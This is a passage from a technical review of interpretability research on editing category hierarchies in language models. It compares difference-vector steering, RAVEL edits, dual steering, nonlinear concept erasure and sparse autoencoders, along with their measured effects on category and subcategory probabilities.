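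An edit to an inner layer works only if later layers respond to it, and the model may not use a category that a researcher can read from that layer. Sakata and colleagues' directions often identified categories in a kind of tree they had not been fitted on, but mostly failed to change the model's answers there. Reading categories is enough for some purposes, such as explaining a classification. Nguyen and colleagues' image classifier explains a picture of a cat as "animal" plus the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and from "mammal" to "cat".

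Further training can also make an old difference vector inaccurate. When Shang and colleagues trained CLIP further on image classification, the average cosine between old and new differences in the deep layers fell from 1.0 to 0.72. The positions of individual images hardly changed by a similar measure, so comparing only positions would have missed the change in the differences.

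## Experiments that edit one level of a category tree

Several experiments have changed one level of a category tree and then checked another. None of those described here added a difference vector such as "bird" minus "animal" and measured P(animal), but each covers part of that test.

### From plants to animals

Park and colleagues tried three edits on Gemma-2B. For the first, they subtracted the vector for "plant" from the vector for "animal", scaled the result to length one and added it to the context vector at the final layer. They then calculated how much the log-odds between pairs of words changed. The edit should favour animal words over plant words but not reptiles over mammals. The other two edits followed the same plan.

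| Edit | Pairs that should change | Change in log-odds | Pairs that should not change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | plant, animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal, reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | fluid, solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal, food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | scientist, contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete, player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The ± values are standard deviations across word pairs. A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The average change for mammals against reptiles is about 1% as large, so on average the edit barely changes the odds between the two subcategories, as Definition 3 requires.

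These results hold for every text, because the change in log-odds between two tokens does not depend on the context vector. One can therefore calculate the whole table from the token vectors alone. The table can't include P(animal), because that probability depends on the text.

The averages also hide large changes in single pairs, although an exact reading of Theorem 4 allows no spread between pairs. Whitening gives the token vectors a variance of one in every direction, so adding any vector of length one changes the log-odds between two randomly drawn tokens by an amount with a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The standard deviation for mammals and reptiles is only slightly lower, at 1.22, and for crystals and foods it is higher, at 1.54. The edit therefore changes the odds between a pair such as "dog" and "lizard" about as much as between two arbitrary tokens. If the changes are roughly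 normally distributed, about 40% of the mammal and reptile pairs move by more than one unit, which multiplies or divides their odds by more than 2.7.

Park and colleagues estimated these vectors from the full word lists, and the table has no shuffled control. Shared words alone could produce this pattern, as they did for the right angles measured with full lists. The averages near zero are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about animals.

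All three edits change a category and check its subcategories. The question about "bird" minus "animal" is whether changing a subcategory also changes its category. The same calculation would not be enough to answer this, because birds would become more likely relative to plants while other animals became less likely relative to them. An average that counts every pair equally could be close to zero even if P(animal) changed a lot.

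### Swapping a category inside the network

Sakata and colleagues edited inner layers instead, using the category directions from their fitted linear maps. To make the model continue "Paris is part of" with "Germany", they changed the inner vector h at the last token of "Paris" as follows:

h ← h + β |h| (v(Germany) − v(France)).

They did this at every layer. Both directions have length one, |h| is the length of the vector being edited, and β sets the strength. The added vector is a sibling contrast, since France and Germany are both in Europe.

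The researchers counted the edit as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". For category names with several tokens, they compared the probability of each name's least likely token. In the table, the number after the slash is this success rate, and the number before it is the share of items whose category the directions identified correctly without any edit.

| Identified / changed (%) | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
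|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76 / 63 | 69 / 14 | 92 / 69 | 96 / 75 | 90 / 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 / 65 | 53 / 12 | 88 / 64 | 96 / 52 | 75 / 53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 / 55 | 62 / 19 | 92 / 46 | 98 / 52 | 81 / 35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 76 / 55 | 58 / 12 | 85 / 25 | 90 / 46 | 80 / 12 |

Editing succeeded less often than identification in every case. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right category for 80% of organisms but changed the model's preference for only 12%.

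The success rate also depended heavily on the prompt. The results above come from prompts that list the possible answers. When the researchers instead used a series of statements of the form "X is a Y", the edits succeeded more often for every model and every kind of tree. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the success rate rose from 12% to 47%. The low rates with the first prompt therefore don't show that the directions have little effect on the model in general.

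The success criterion compares only two probabilities. If an edit lowers "France" from 0.90 to 0.03 and raises "Germany" from 0.02 to 0.04, it counts as a success, even though the model now assigns a probability of 0.93 to other answers. The experiment therefore tests whether the odds between two siblings changed, but does not measure their total probability.

Sakata and colleagues report only these two scores, so we don't know what happened to the items' other properties. In one successful edit, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Hank Aaron from "baseball player" to "soccer player". An isolated edit should leave him an athlete with the same birthplace. In another, the model placed the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan. This edit should change the city's region from Southern to Eastern Asia but keep it in Asia. The researchers' trees already contain these broader levels, so the researchers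 could check them by asking the edited model one more question.

### Changing a city's country but not its continent

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that also tests other properties after an edit. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For a city, the properties are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Every city in France is in Europe, so "in France" is a subcategory of "in Europe". A test that changes a city's country and then checks its continent therefore edits the narrower level and checks the broader one.

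The edits copy information from one text to another. The researchers run the model on a text such as "Tokyo is a large city" and copy part of the inner vector at the last token of "Tokyo". They then run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the same part of the vector for "Paris" with the copy. If the model answers "Asia", that part affects which continent the model names. They make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French" if the edit changes only the continent.

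The cause score is the percentage of tests in which the target property takes the new city's value. The isolation score is the percentage of tests in which each other property keeps its old value, averaged over those properties. The final score is the mean of the two.

The best methods in the study learn which part of the vector to replace. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of directions only to change the target property. A multi-task version, MDAS, also trains them to preserve the others. These are the scores for Llama2-7B on cities that the researchers had not used in training:

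| Property edited | DAS: cause | DAS: isolation | MDAS: cause | MDAS: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86 | 67 | 69 | 92 |
| Country | 84 | 30 | 66 | 83 |
| Language | 74 | 36 | 52 | 86 |

Protecting the other properties made the edits less effective. Without protection, changing the country also changed the other properties in most tests. MDAS greatly reduced these unwanted changes, but it still could not separate country from language. All five supervised methods in the study had trouble separating these two, which suggests that the model itself links them. Language and continent were easier to separate.

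The links between properties also cause a problem with the scoring. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, the consistent answer about its continent is "Asia", but the isolation score counts that as an error and "Europe" as correct. An edit that moved Paris to Japan and Asia but preserved the other four properties would have an isolation score of 80%, while one that moved Paris to Japan but kept it in Europe could score 100%. If the edit moves Paris to Germany instead, the continent question can't detect whether the edit also copied the continent, because the answer is "Europe" either way.

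Huang and colleagues knew that a city's country determines its continent. They deliberately chose properties that are linked in different ways, and they treat a failure to separate two properties as a finding about the model. That is reasonable for studying how the model stores knowledge, but it makes the score less suitable for judging the quality of an edit, because a good edit should also change whatever logically follows from it.

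Later studies that use RAVEL have kept this rule. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which tests a sparse autoencoder, gives the example of changing Paris's country to Japan, after which "Japanese" counts as a wrong answer for the city's language. A country does not strictly determine a city's language, so this case is less clear than that of the continent, but the score treats both the same way. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used MDAS to separate a city's language from its other five properties in Llama-3.1-8B. Its training data tested the language five times as often as the other properties. This favours changing the language over preserving the other properties, so isolation scores from different studies may not be comparable.

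The average of the two scores can also be misleading. An edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 100, for an average of 50. In Huang and colleagues' results, a sparse autoencoder changed the language in only 5% of tests and preserved the other properties in 92%, for an average of 48. DAS averaged only 55 on the same property, although it changed the language in 74% of tests.

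The version of RAVEL for sparse autoencoders still uses this average. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes the procedure: researchers keep only the facts that the model reliably knows, use trained probes to choose the autoencoder's features for each property, and then average the two scores. *C²R* (2026) found that its new training method scored about the same as the ordinary one, even though it reduced feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "animal" fails to respond to birds because a narrower feature responds instead. The average may therefore miss improvements that matter for category trees.

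RAVEL also records only the model's top answer, so the probability of "Europe" could fall from 0.95 to 0.40 and the test would show no change as long as no other answer became more likely than "Europe".

### Measuring shares and totals separately

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, come closest to the measurement we need. They list possible answers to each question, then split the model's output into the total probability of those answers, Z, and each answer's share of that total, qᵢ. If the answers were all the animal words, Z would be P(animal), and the combined share of the bird words would be P(bird | animal).

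This split also shows what a common way of training edits asks for. Let τᵢ be the share that the edit should give to answer i. The usual training loss is −Σ τᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the answer's probability. Since pᵢ = Z·qᵢ and the target shares add up to one,

−Σ τᵢ log pᵢ = −Σ τᵢ log qᵢ − log Z.

The first term on the right depends only on the shares, and the second rewards a high total. Muratore and Mathis compared three versions of this loss. One drops the second term, so it trains what we have called a conditional edit. The full version also trains the edit to raise the total. The third trains the edit to leave the total unchanged, as an isolated edit would.

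They tested the effect on totals with addition problems in Gemma-2-2B. For "47 + 28 =", the set contains 75, the correct answer, and 65, the result of forgetting to carry the one. They trained an edit at layer 21 to make the model give whichever answer they requested.

| Training loss | Total probability kept | Success when choosing between the two answers | Success when any answer is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
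| Shares only | 0.291 | 93.2% | 63.7% |
| Shares and a high total | 0.661 | 77.3% | 75.0% |

The edit trained only on shares was better at switching between the two answers, but it moved about 70% of their total probability to other outputs. When the model could answer freely, it often gave some other number. This is direct evidence from a real model that an edit can switch between answers in a set and still lower the set's total probability.

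Preserving the total may not always reduce accuracy. On a multiple-choice task, Muratore and Mathis copied information between questions, much as in RAVEL. The version trained to keep the total moved the answer correctly in 91.1% of cases, and the version trained only on shares did so in 90.8%. The difference is within the variation between runs.

These edits are not difference vectors. In the addition experiment, a trained controller calculates a new edit for each prompt from the model's current shares, so, unlike a fixed vector, it can respond to the context. The two sums are not a category and a subcategory of words, although the arithmetic of shares and totals is the same.

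Muratore and Mathis also applied their method to RAVEL's cities, where it did worse than DAS for every model and property they measured. The method takes its training targets from the possible answers, and they think it did worse because the model spreads its probability thinly over those answers. For this task they put all the names of countries, continents and languages into one set, so the set's total probability could stay the same even if probability moved from countries to continents. A test of category trees would need a separate total for each level.

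### Switching off a category and everything in it

A language model's next-token probabilities are always consistent across the levels of a category tree. P(animal) sums the probabilities of all animal words, including the bird words, so P(bird) can never exceed it. Some other models calculate a separate number for each concept, and these numbers can be inconsistent.

Concept bottleneck models classify images in two steps. They first score a list of human-readable concepts, then choose a class from those scores alone. A user can correct a mistake by changing a concept's score, but in an ordinary model of this kind, switching off "animal" leaves "dog" on.

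Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, prevent this by design. They place concepts in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches does in a tree. Each concept has a cone, and the cones of general concepts are wider. When a user switches off a category, the system also switches off every concept for which

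φ < η·ω,

where φ is the angle between the narrower concept and the axis of the category's cone, ω is half the cone's opening angle, and η is a tolerance. Uyterlinde and colleagues found that a fixed tolerance did not work at all levels of the tree. They made it grow with the category's distance from the centre, at a rate fitted to about 10,000 pairs from WordNet.

The rule applies only downwards. Switching off "bird" leaves "animal" unchanged, as it should, because the image may show another animal. This kind of model has separate scores for "bird" and "animal", so editing "bird" alone is easy. It is difficult in a language model because the same token probabilities make up the totals for both categories.

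The cones do not make the scores consistent before a user intervenes. Uyterlinde and colleagues measured how often an active subcategory, such as "school", came with its active category, "building". On a large set of scene photographs, this happened 84% of the time at their loosest setting, compared with 63% for a model without cones. At the strictest setting the figures were 17% and 8%, so even with cones most active subcategories lacked their category. The paper's description of the scores as hierarchically consistent "by construction" is therefore too strong.

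They also tested corrections on images that the models had misclassified. Switching off a concept that was not in the image led to the right class for 19% more images than in the model without cones. This figure measures only the final classification, not whether the system switched off the right subcategories. Nor could they check the subcategories against WordNet, because none of the concepts that contributed most to the errors had subcategories there.

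### The missing test

A direct test would add v(bird) − v(animal) in many texts and record P(animal) and P(bird | animal) before and after. Starting at the final layer takes the least computation, because the researcher can run the model once per text to get the context vector, then calculate the effect of any edit from the token vectors.

The choice of texts matters most. The researcher should take several thousand natural texts after which the model gives animals a moderate probability, perhaps between 0.1 and 0.9, so that P(animal) can rise or fall. They should then sort the texts by the share of that probability that birds have before the edit. If all the texts give birds a similar share, a conditional edit could look isolated by coincidence.

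The results should include the change in each text as well as the average. In the earlier examples of the meadow, the barn and the treetops, P(animal) changed by −0.01, −0.18 and +0.19. The average is almost exactly zero because the last two changes cancel, although the edit was far from isolated in those two texts. The researcher should also test several edit strengths, since an edit can look isolated at only one.

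Three comparisons would help to interpret the results:

- Adding v(animal) alone should change P(animal) but leave the share of birds roughly as it was. If it doesn't, the estimated vectors are too inaccurate for the main test.
- Adding the difference vector with the correction for each context should keep P(animal) roughly constant, which shows how much change comes from imperfect vectors alone.
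- Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much both quantities change under any edit of that size.

The researcher should compute the probabilities with the softmax formula, because counts of sampled words can miss changes in unlikely words. Many bird names take several tokens, and a first token such as "wood" could begin "woodpecker" or "wooden". The researcher could restrict the test to animals with single-token names and check whether the results change when the model scores whole names. The researcher should also hold out some words when estimating the vectors, and keep all forms of a word on the same side of the split.

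At the final layer, theory already predicts that P(animal) will rise in some texts and fall in others, so the test would mainly measure how large these changes are in ordinary text. The theory does not cover inner layers, so the result there is unknown. If P(bird | animal) rose after an edit at an inner layer while P(animal) stayed the same, whatever the initial share of birds, that would be good evidence for an isolated edit. The researcher would have to estimate new vectors for each layer, for example by averaging that layer's activations on texts about birds and on texts about animals in general.

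The same design would work for behaviours that span many tokens. A researcher could test the vector for "polite refusal" minus "refusal" by generating complete replies to many requests, then counting how many are refusals and how many of those are polite.

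## Edit methods designed to leave other concepts unchanged

No fixed vector added at the final layer can raise the share of birds among animals and also keep P(animal) unchanged in every text. A method that protects other concepts has to compute a new edit for each text, work at an inner layer, or offer a weaker guarantee. Researchers proposed several such methods in 2025 and 2026, mostly for matched alternatives such as male and female or English and French. The guarantees of these methods may not hold for a category and its subcategory.

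### Adding the probe to the expected token vector

Ordinary steering adds a concept direction to the context vector ℓ. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues add it instead to the expected token vector m(ℓ), the average of all token vectors weighted by their current probabilities. They call the function that takes ℓ to m(ℓ) the dual map, and the method dual steering. Given a linear probe β for the target concept, dual steering looks for a new context vector ℓ′ such that

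m(ℓ′) = m(ℓ) + tβ,

where t sets the strength. The motivation is the mismatch between probes and displacements from the first section. A probe is something we multiply with a context vector, and so is a token vector, so it makes more sense to add β to an average of token vectors than to ℓ.

The guarantee uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P:

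KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

By Theorem 3.1, if one context vector ℓ′ changes the output distribution least among all those for which the probe has a chosen value c, it satisfies the dual steering equation. The change is measured by the KL divergence from the original distribution, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. To see why the theorem holds, suppose ℓ′ moves by a small step u. This changes the divergence by (m(ℓ′) − m(ℓ))·u. At the minimum, that change must be zero for every u that leaves the probe's value unchanged, which means every u at right angles to β. So m(ℓ′) − m(ℓ) must be a multiple of β.

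This part of the theorem limits the total change in the output, including the intended change. To get a guarantee for other concepts, Park and colleagues assume that the distribution is "concept-factorizable". The table shows invented probabilities after the text "He is my".

| | father | mother | uncle | aunt | friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| After an ideal edit | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

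Before the edit, the male word has 80% of the probability in both pairs. We can therefore describe the distribution by a gender split of 80 to 20 and a separate off-target distribution: 0.50 for a parent, 0.25 for a parent's sibling and 0.25 for a friend. The ideal edit changes only the split. If "uncle" had 0.05 and "aunt" 0.20, no single split would fit both pairs, and the distribution would not be factorizable. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that a distribution is factorizable only if all pairs have the same log-odds.

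For factorizable distributions, the KL divergence is the sum of two terms. The first is the divergence between the old and new gender splits, multiplied by the pairs' original total probability. The second is the divergence between the old and new off-target distributions. If the probe is accurate, all context vectors with the same probe value have the same gender split, so the first term is constant and minimising the sum minimises the second term. The theorem therefore guarantees the smallest off-target change possible at that probe value, which may not be zero.

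### How dual steering works in practice

The covariance matrix from the earlier section converts small steps in ℓ into steps in m(ℓ). To move m(ℓ) along β, one therefore solves

Cov(g | ℓ) Δℓ = εβ

for Δℓ, takes a small step, and recomputes the matrix.

Sometimes there is no solution, because an average of token vectors can't lie outside the region they enclose, and a confident model's average is already close to the edge of that region. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the covariance matrix contains almost no variation in the direction from "father" to "mother". Park and colleagues report that this happens often, so they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance. This first spreads the probability over more tokens, but the resulting steps no longer follow β exactly.

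They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with more than 300 word pairs, for edits such as changing plain verbs to third-person forms or English words to French. They also tested it on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images, where the possible outputs are images instead of words. One edit changes cats to dogs, so a picture of a cat with a bicycle is paired with one of a dog with a bicycle. A picture of both a cat and a dog has no counterpart, so its probability should stay the same.

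The researchers compared dual steering with ordinary addition of the same probe when both gave the target concept equal probability. They measured the total probability of the pairs, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution, and changes in the ranking of off-target outputs. When the probes were computed as differences between average expected token vectors, dual steering did better on all three measures. In the cat example, ordinary addition made the picture with both animals the most probable output partway through the edit, while dual steering moved probability directly from cats to dogs.

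When probes were computed from average context vectors, ordinary addition also often kept the pairs' total steady and its KL divergence low, but it could still change the ranking considerably. The language-model tests also used texts after which the three most probable tokens belonged to one side of the pairs and together had a probability of at least 0.7. The broader category therefore already had most of the probability before the edit, which limits how far its total could rise.

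The probes did not fully meet the theorem's assumption either. The theorem assumes that edited and natural texts with the same probe value have the same probability of the target concept, but texts edited with dual steering usually had a lower probability than natural texts.

Wang and colleagues extended the idea to inner layers. They calculated how a small change at an inner layer alters the output probabilities, then chose the change that moves the concept by a set amount with the least total effect. On three verb-form concepts, five other steering methods typically had 1.4 to 6.5 times as much off-target divergence as theirs in GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 to 3.6 times as much in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. But their measure leaves out the paired words and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. If an edit halved the pairs' total probability and spread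 the difference proportionally over all other words, the measure would be zero, so we can't tell from these results whether that total was preserved.

### Birds have no matched partners

"Father" has a natural partner in "mother", but no mammal or fish is the counterpart of "robin". We can avoid choosing partners by treating all birds as one outcome and all other animals as another. This leaves only one pair, and the distribution is automatically factorizable because P(bird) is always P(animal) times P(bird | animal). An isolated edit should preserve the off-target distribution, which contains P(animal) and the probabilities of all non-animals.

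The difficulty is the probe. Theorem 3.1 assumes that the log-odds of the concept are a linear function of ℓ for every context vector. For birds against other animals, this means

ln Σ exp(ℓ·g(bird)) − ln Σ exp(ℓ·g(other animal)) = β·ℓ + b,

with one sum over all birds and the other over all other animals. If no two tokens have the same vector, this can hold for every ℓ only if adding β to the token vectors of the other animals gives exactly the token vectors of the birds. Every bird would then have a partner among the other animals, always at the same displacement. The matched pairs that we tried to avoid are therefore necessary after all, and no exact probe for "bird" among animals exists without them.

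If the theory of category trees holds exactly, dual steering with the difference vector v(bird) − v(animal) as β can nevertheless raise P(bird) while leaving P(animal) unchanged in every text, which ordinary steering cannot do. As shown earlier, P(animal) stays the same whenever m(ℓ) moves at right angles to v(animal), and adding any multiple of the difference vector moves m(ℓ) in such a direction. With the squared lengths used earlier, 1 for "animal" and 2 for "bird", adding t times the difference vector raises P(bird) by t/2.

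This edit still has side effects. The table uses the barn example in the six-token vocabulary, with invented probabilities for the individual words. The last two edits have the same effect on P(bird).

| | robin | owl | dog | trout | Non-animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.600 |
| Difference vector added to ℓ | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.143 | 0.043 | 0.779 |
| The same, with the correction for context | 0.051 | 0.013 | 0.259 | 0.078 | 0.600 |
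| Difference vector added to m(ℓ) | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.273 | 0.063 | 0.600 |

Dual steering gives every bird the same amount of probability, 0.027, and takes the same amount from every other animal, so the odds of "robin" against "owl" fall from 4:1 to about 1.2:1. It preserves the broader concept but changes narrower ones, whereas adding the difference vector to ℓ does the opposite. The correction from the earlier section, which adds a suitable amount of v(animal) for each text, preserves both.

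Taking equal amounts also limits the edit's strength. In this example, the probability of "trout" falls to zero once P(bird) reaches 0.19. A real vocabulary contains many animal words with almost no probability in any given text, so a real model is likely to reach the boundary problem early. The adjusted steps that Park and colleagues use there need not be at right angles to v(animal), so P(animal) may change. Their experiments involve only matched pairs, so the size of that change is unknown.

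### Erasing a concept and decoding with a new value

Another approach is to separate the concept from everything else and then put the pieces back together with a different value. In Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, an encoder turns a model's internal vector x into a code z = e(x), and a decoder rebuilds x from the code and the concept's value c. The training loss is

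mean squared reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(z, c),

where HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence, and λ sets its weight. If z contains no information about gender, for example, the decoder has to get the gender from c. To edit a vector, one encodes it and decodes the code with a new value c′.

Simai and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the right vector under ideal conditions. They assume that the concept's value c and some remaining content u together determine x, that different combinations of c and u give different vectors, and that u is independent of c. The reconstruction must be perfect, and z must also be independent of c. They also need a technical condition that rules out relabelling the remaining content.

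"Bird" and "animal" violate the independence assumption. If c records whether the text calls for a bird, then u should record whether it calls for an animal, but any text that calls for a bird also calls for an animal. Removing all information about birds from the code therefore also removes some information about animals. And if we decode a text about a rose with the value "bird", a correct output must change from a non-animal to an animal. One way to avoid this is to train only on texts about animals, so that c chooses between birds and other animals. All the texts then share the broader category, although habits and habitats may still depend on whether the animal is a bird.

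Simai and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They generated artificial data with a four-valued concept and three other quantities, then made one of these quantities increasingly dependent on the concept. Erasure still worked at every level of dependence, but it removed more of the dependent quantity as the dependence grew. A classifier judged every edit successful, yet the mean squared error against the correct edited vector rose from 0.011 without dependence to 0.206 at full dependence. Leaving the vector unedited gave an error of about 1.5. Checking only the target concept would have missed the increase in error.

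The text-generation experiment applied the method to Llama-2-7B's final layer to try to change the gender in short professional biographies. The results show a problem with replacing the whole vector.

| | Texts where the model favours the target gender | Target / original gender words | Perplexity | Profession recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 27 / 13 | 2.28 | 56.2% |
| Activation addition | 92.6% | 32 / 3 | 2.36 | 56.2% |
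| Matching mean and covariance | 90.2% | 109 / 0 | 3.53 | 54.4% |
| Replace the vector with the decoder's output | 99.2% | 8 / 0 | 8.97 | 49.5% |
| Add the decoder's change to the vector | 89.5% | 39 / 0 | 2.46 | 56.1% |

Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when the unedited model assigns the generated text a higher probability. Small reconstruction errors accumulate when the decoder's output replaces the vector at every token. Simai and colleagues avoid this by decoding the same code with the old value and with the new one, then adding only the difference between the two outputs to the original vector. This difference can vary with the text, unlike the fixed vector in activation addition.

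The word counts show roughly whether an edit changes a category's total, in this case the total number of gendered words. Adding the decoder's change raised the target gender's share from 68% to 100% and barely changed the total, from 40 words to 39. Matching the mean and covariance also removed the original gender's words but increased the total to 109. However, the total with the fixed vector was 35, and the counts are too small to establish a difference between 35 and 39.

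The new method also had little advantage over a fixed shift in classification tests on biographies. The fixed shift added the difference between the two genders' average vectors. With BERT, an older language model, it preserved professions about as well as the new method, with 78.18% of classifications correct compared with 78.20%. On vectors from DeepSeek and LLaMA models, the fixed shift did slightly better. Gender is close to the kind of separable concept for which a fixed vector should work.

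Toxicity is harder to separate from content. In the prompts that Simai and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-7B, the topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Their method lowered the average toxicity of the continuations from 0.163 to 0.074. Activation addition lowered it to 0.076, but its text was slightly less natural and less similar to the prompt's topic.

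### Learning single changes from mixed ones

Dual steering and the conditional decoder both need a probe or labels for the target concept. Sparse shift autoencoders are designed to find concept vectors without either. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways. In one example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame". The description, colour and texture change, but the shape and the object do not.

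The researchers subtract one text's final-layer vector from the other's and train a linear autoencoder to rebuild the difference with as few component changes as possible. If concepts combine linearly, each difference is a sum of single-concept changes. Correct components would then require only three changes for the frames, while components that mixed colour with shape would usually require more. Each column of the decoder can serve as a steering vector.

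Joshi and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct single-concept vectors, apart from their order and scale. Their proof requires that the vectors of the varying concepts be linearly independent and that, for any two concepts, some pairs change one without the other. The concepts can be correlated, but the sizes of the changes must vary continuously.

A category and its subcategory can meet the diversity condition. Going from "dog" to "rose" changes "animal" but not "bird", and going from "robin" to "dog" changes "bird" but not "animal". But category membership is all or nothing, so its changes don't vary continuously in size. Let a be the animal vector and b the part specific to birds. A change from "robin" to "dog" removes b, one from "dog" to "rose" removes a, and one from "robin" to "rose" removes a + b. Suppose these make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the pairs.

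With a and b as the two components, the average pair needs 1.5 changes, because the pairs that go from "robin" to "rose" need two. With b and a + b as components, the average is only 1.2, so the sparser solution has no separate vector for "animal". Which solution is sparser depends on which changes are common in the data, not on which concepts are natural. Even if the method does recover b, that is a fixed vector like "bird" minus "animal", which still can't preserve P(animal) in every text.

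Joshi and colleagues scored how well the components matched known concepts, with 1 being a perfect match. The last column is for a probe trained with the correct labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of single words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Bias in Bios (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
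| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

GemmaScope is a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. The new method's clearest advantage was on correlated concepts, the case its theory addresses. On refusals, the two methods performed almost equally, and the labelled probe did much better than both.

Vectors with higher scores generally also moved a text's vector closer in angle to the vector of a text with the intended change. In text generation, the gender vector produced female pronouns at a lower strength than GemmaScope's did. That test counted pronouns but did not check whether the rest of the text stayed the same.

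### Why an "animal" feature can fail on birds

An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained on internal vectors instead of on differences between them. Its encoder turns a vector x into a list of feature activations, usually far more than x has dimensions. A sparsity rule leaves only a few active, for example the k largest. The decoder multiplies each active feature's vector by its activation and adds the results to approximate x. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as a set of linear probes trained without labels and the decoder as the part that generates. To steer with a feature, one changes its activation or adds its decoder vector.

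Sparsity can cause a problem called feature absorption when categories form a tree. To represent a text about a bird, an autoencoder could activate one feature for "animal" and another for what is specific to birds. A single feature whose vector is v(bird) would represent the text equally well, and sparsity favors activating one feature instead of two. If the autoencoder learns this single feature, the "animal" feature stays off for birds, although it responds to other animals.

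*A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduced the effect in a toy model in which a rare feature occurs only together with a common one. When the features varied in strength, absorption could be partial, meaning the common feature still responded but more weakly. Partial absorption also appeared when the rare feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time. Someone who uses the "animal" feature to detect texts about animals could therefore miss texts about birds. The vector of a "bird" feature that has absorbed "animal" is close to v(bird), so adding it also promotes animals.

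In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such overlap in the small model Pythia-160m. Adding a subcategory's autoencoder direction at layer 6 had the same median effect on the category's score, relative to others, as adding the category's own direction.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated when a shared direction becomes cheaper, although they use "absorption" for something slightly different: subcategory features collapsing into the category's direction. Suppose each active feature costs λ, k subcategories are active at once, and the part specific to each has squared length α². Representing them separately costs λk. Using only the category's direction costs λ for the one active feature and α²k for the lost detail. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

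λ > α²k / (k − 1).

The threshold falls from 2α² for two active subcategories to about 1.33α² for four, so a collapse becomes more favorable as more subcategories occur together.

Absorption does not always involve subcategories. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined features for the first letters of words and found 7,067 that had absorbed a letter feature. None was a narrower concept contained in the one it absorbed. One responded to 4,379 tokens, only 56% of which began with "s", and replaced the "s" feature on the tokens the two shared. Putting subcategories below categories would not by itself prevent this kind of overlap.

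### Building the tree into the features

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* attaches a small autoencoder to each feature of a larger one. The small autoencoder for "dog" runs only if the "dog" feature is among the k most active, and it contributes its single most active feature, such as "corgi". The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ·SAEⱼ(Dⱼx)),

where the sum runs over the selected top-level features. Here zⱼ is a feature's activation and dⱼ its vector. The matrix Dⱼ projects x into a small space of 4 or 8 dimensions, where the small autoencoder operates, and Uⱼ maps its output back. Because the breed features only add to "dog", they have less reason to absorb it. An additional term in the training loss also rewards the top-level features for reconstructing x by themselves.

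The researchers trained the design on a billion vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. It reconstructed the vectors better than an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of top-level features, and showed less absorption on a first-letter test. Its features also depended less on language. For the same sentence in English and French, the sets of the eight most active features differed by 8.4 features on average, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary design. Because the absorption test uses letters, it provides only indirect evidence about categories such as "dog" and "corgi".

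The experiments covered reconstruction, interpretability and whether the features formed sensible groups, but not steering. The design suggests replacing the "corgi" feature with "greyhound" and leaving "dog" alone. This would keep the "dog" activation in the autoencoder's description unchanged, but the model's later layers could still produce a different total probability for dogs. The breed vectors also need not be at right angles to the "dog" vector, since the training penalty that encourages right angles applies only among top-level features.

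*Tree SAE* (2026) adds a stricter test for whether two features form a category and a subcategory. The broader feature must be active where the narrower one is, and both features' decoder vectors must help reconstruct the narrower concept. This test rules out pairs that merely tend to occur together, but it doesn't measure what happens after an edit.

### Fixed and computed edits

Preserving P(animal) at the final layer requires an edit that depends on the probabilities in the particular text, and only some of the methods can make one.

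| Method | Edit | Main assumption behind the guarantee | Was a category's total measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
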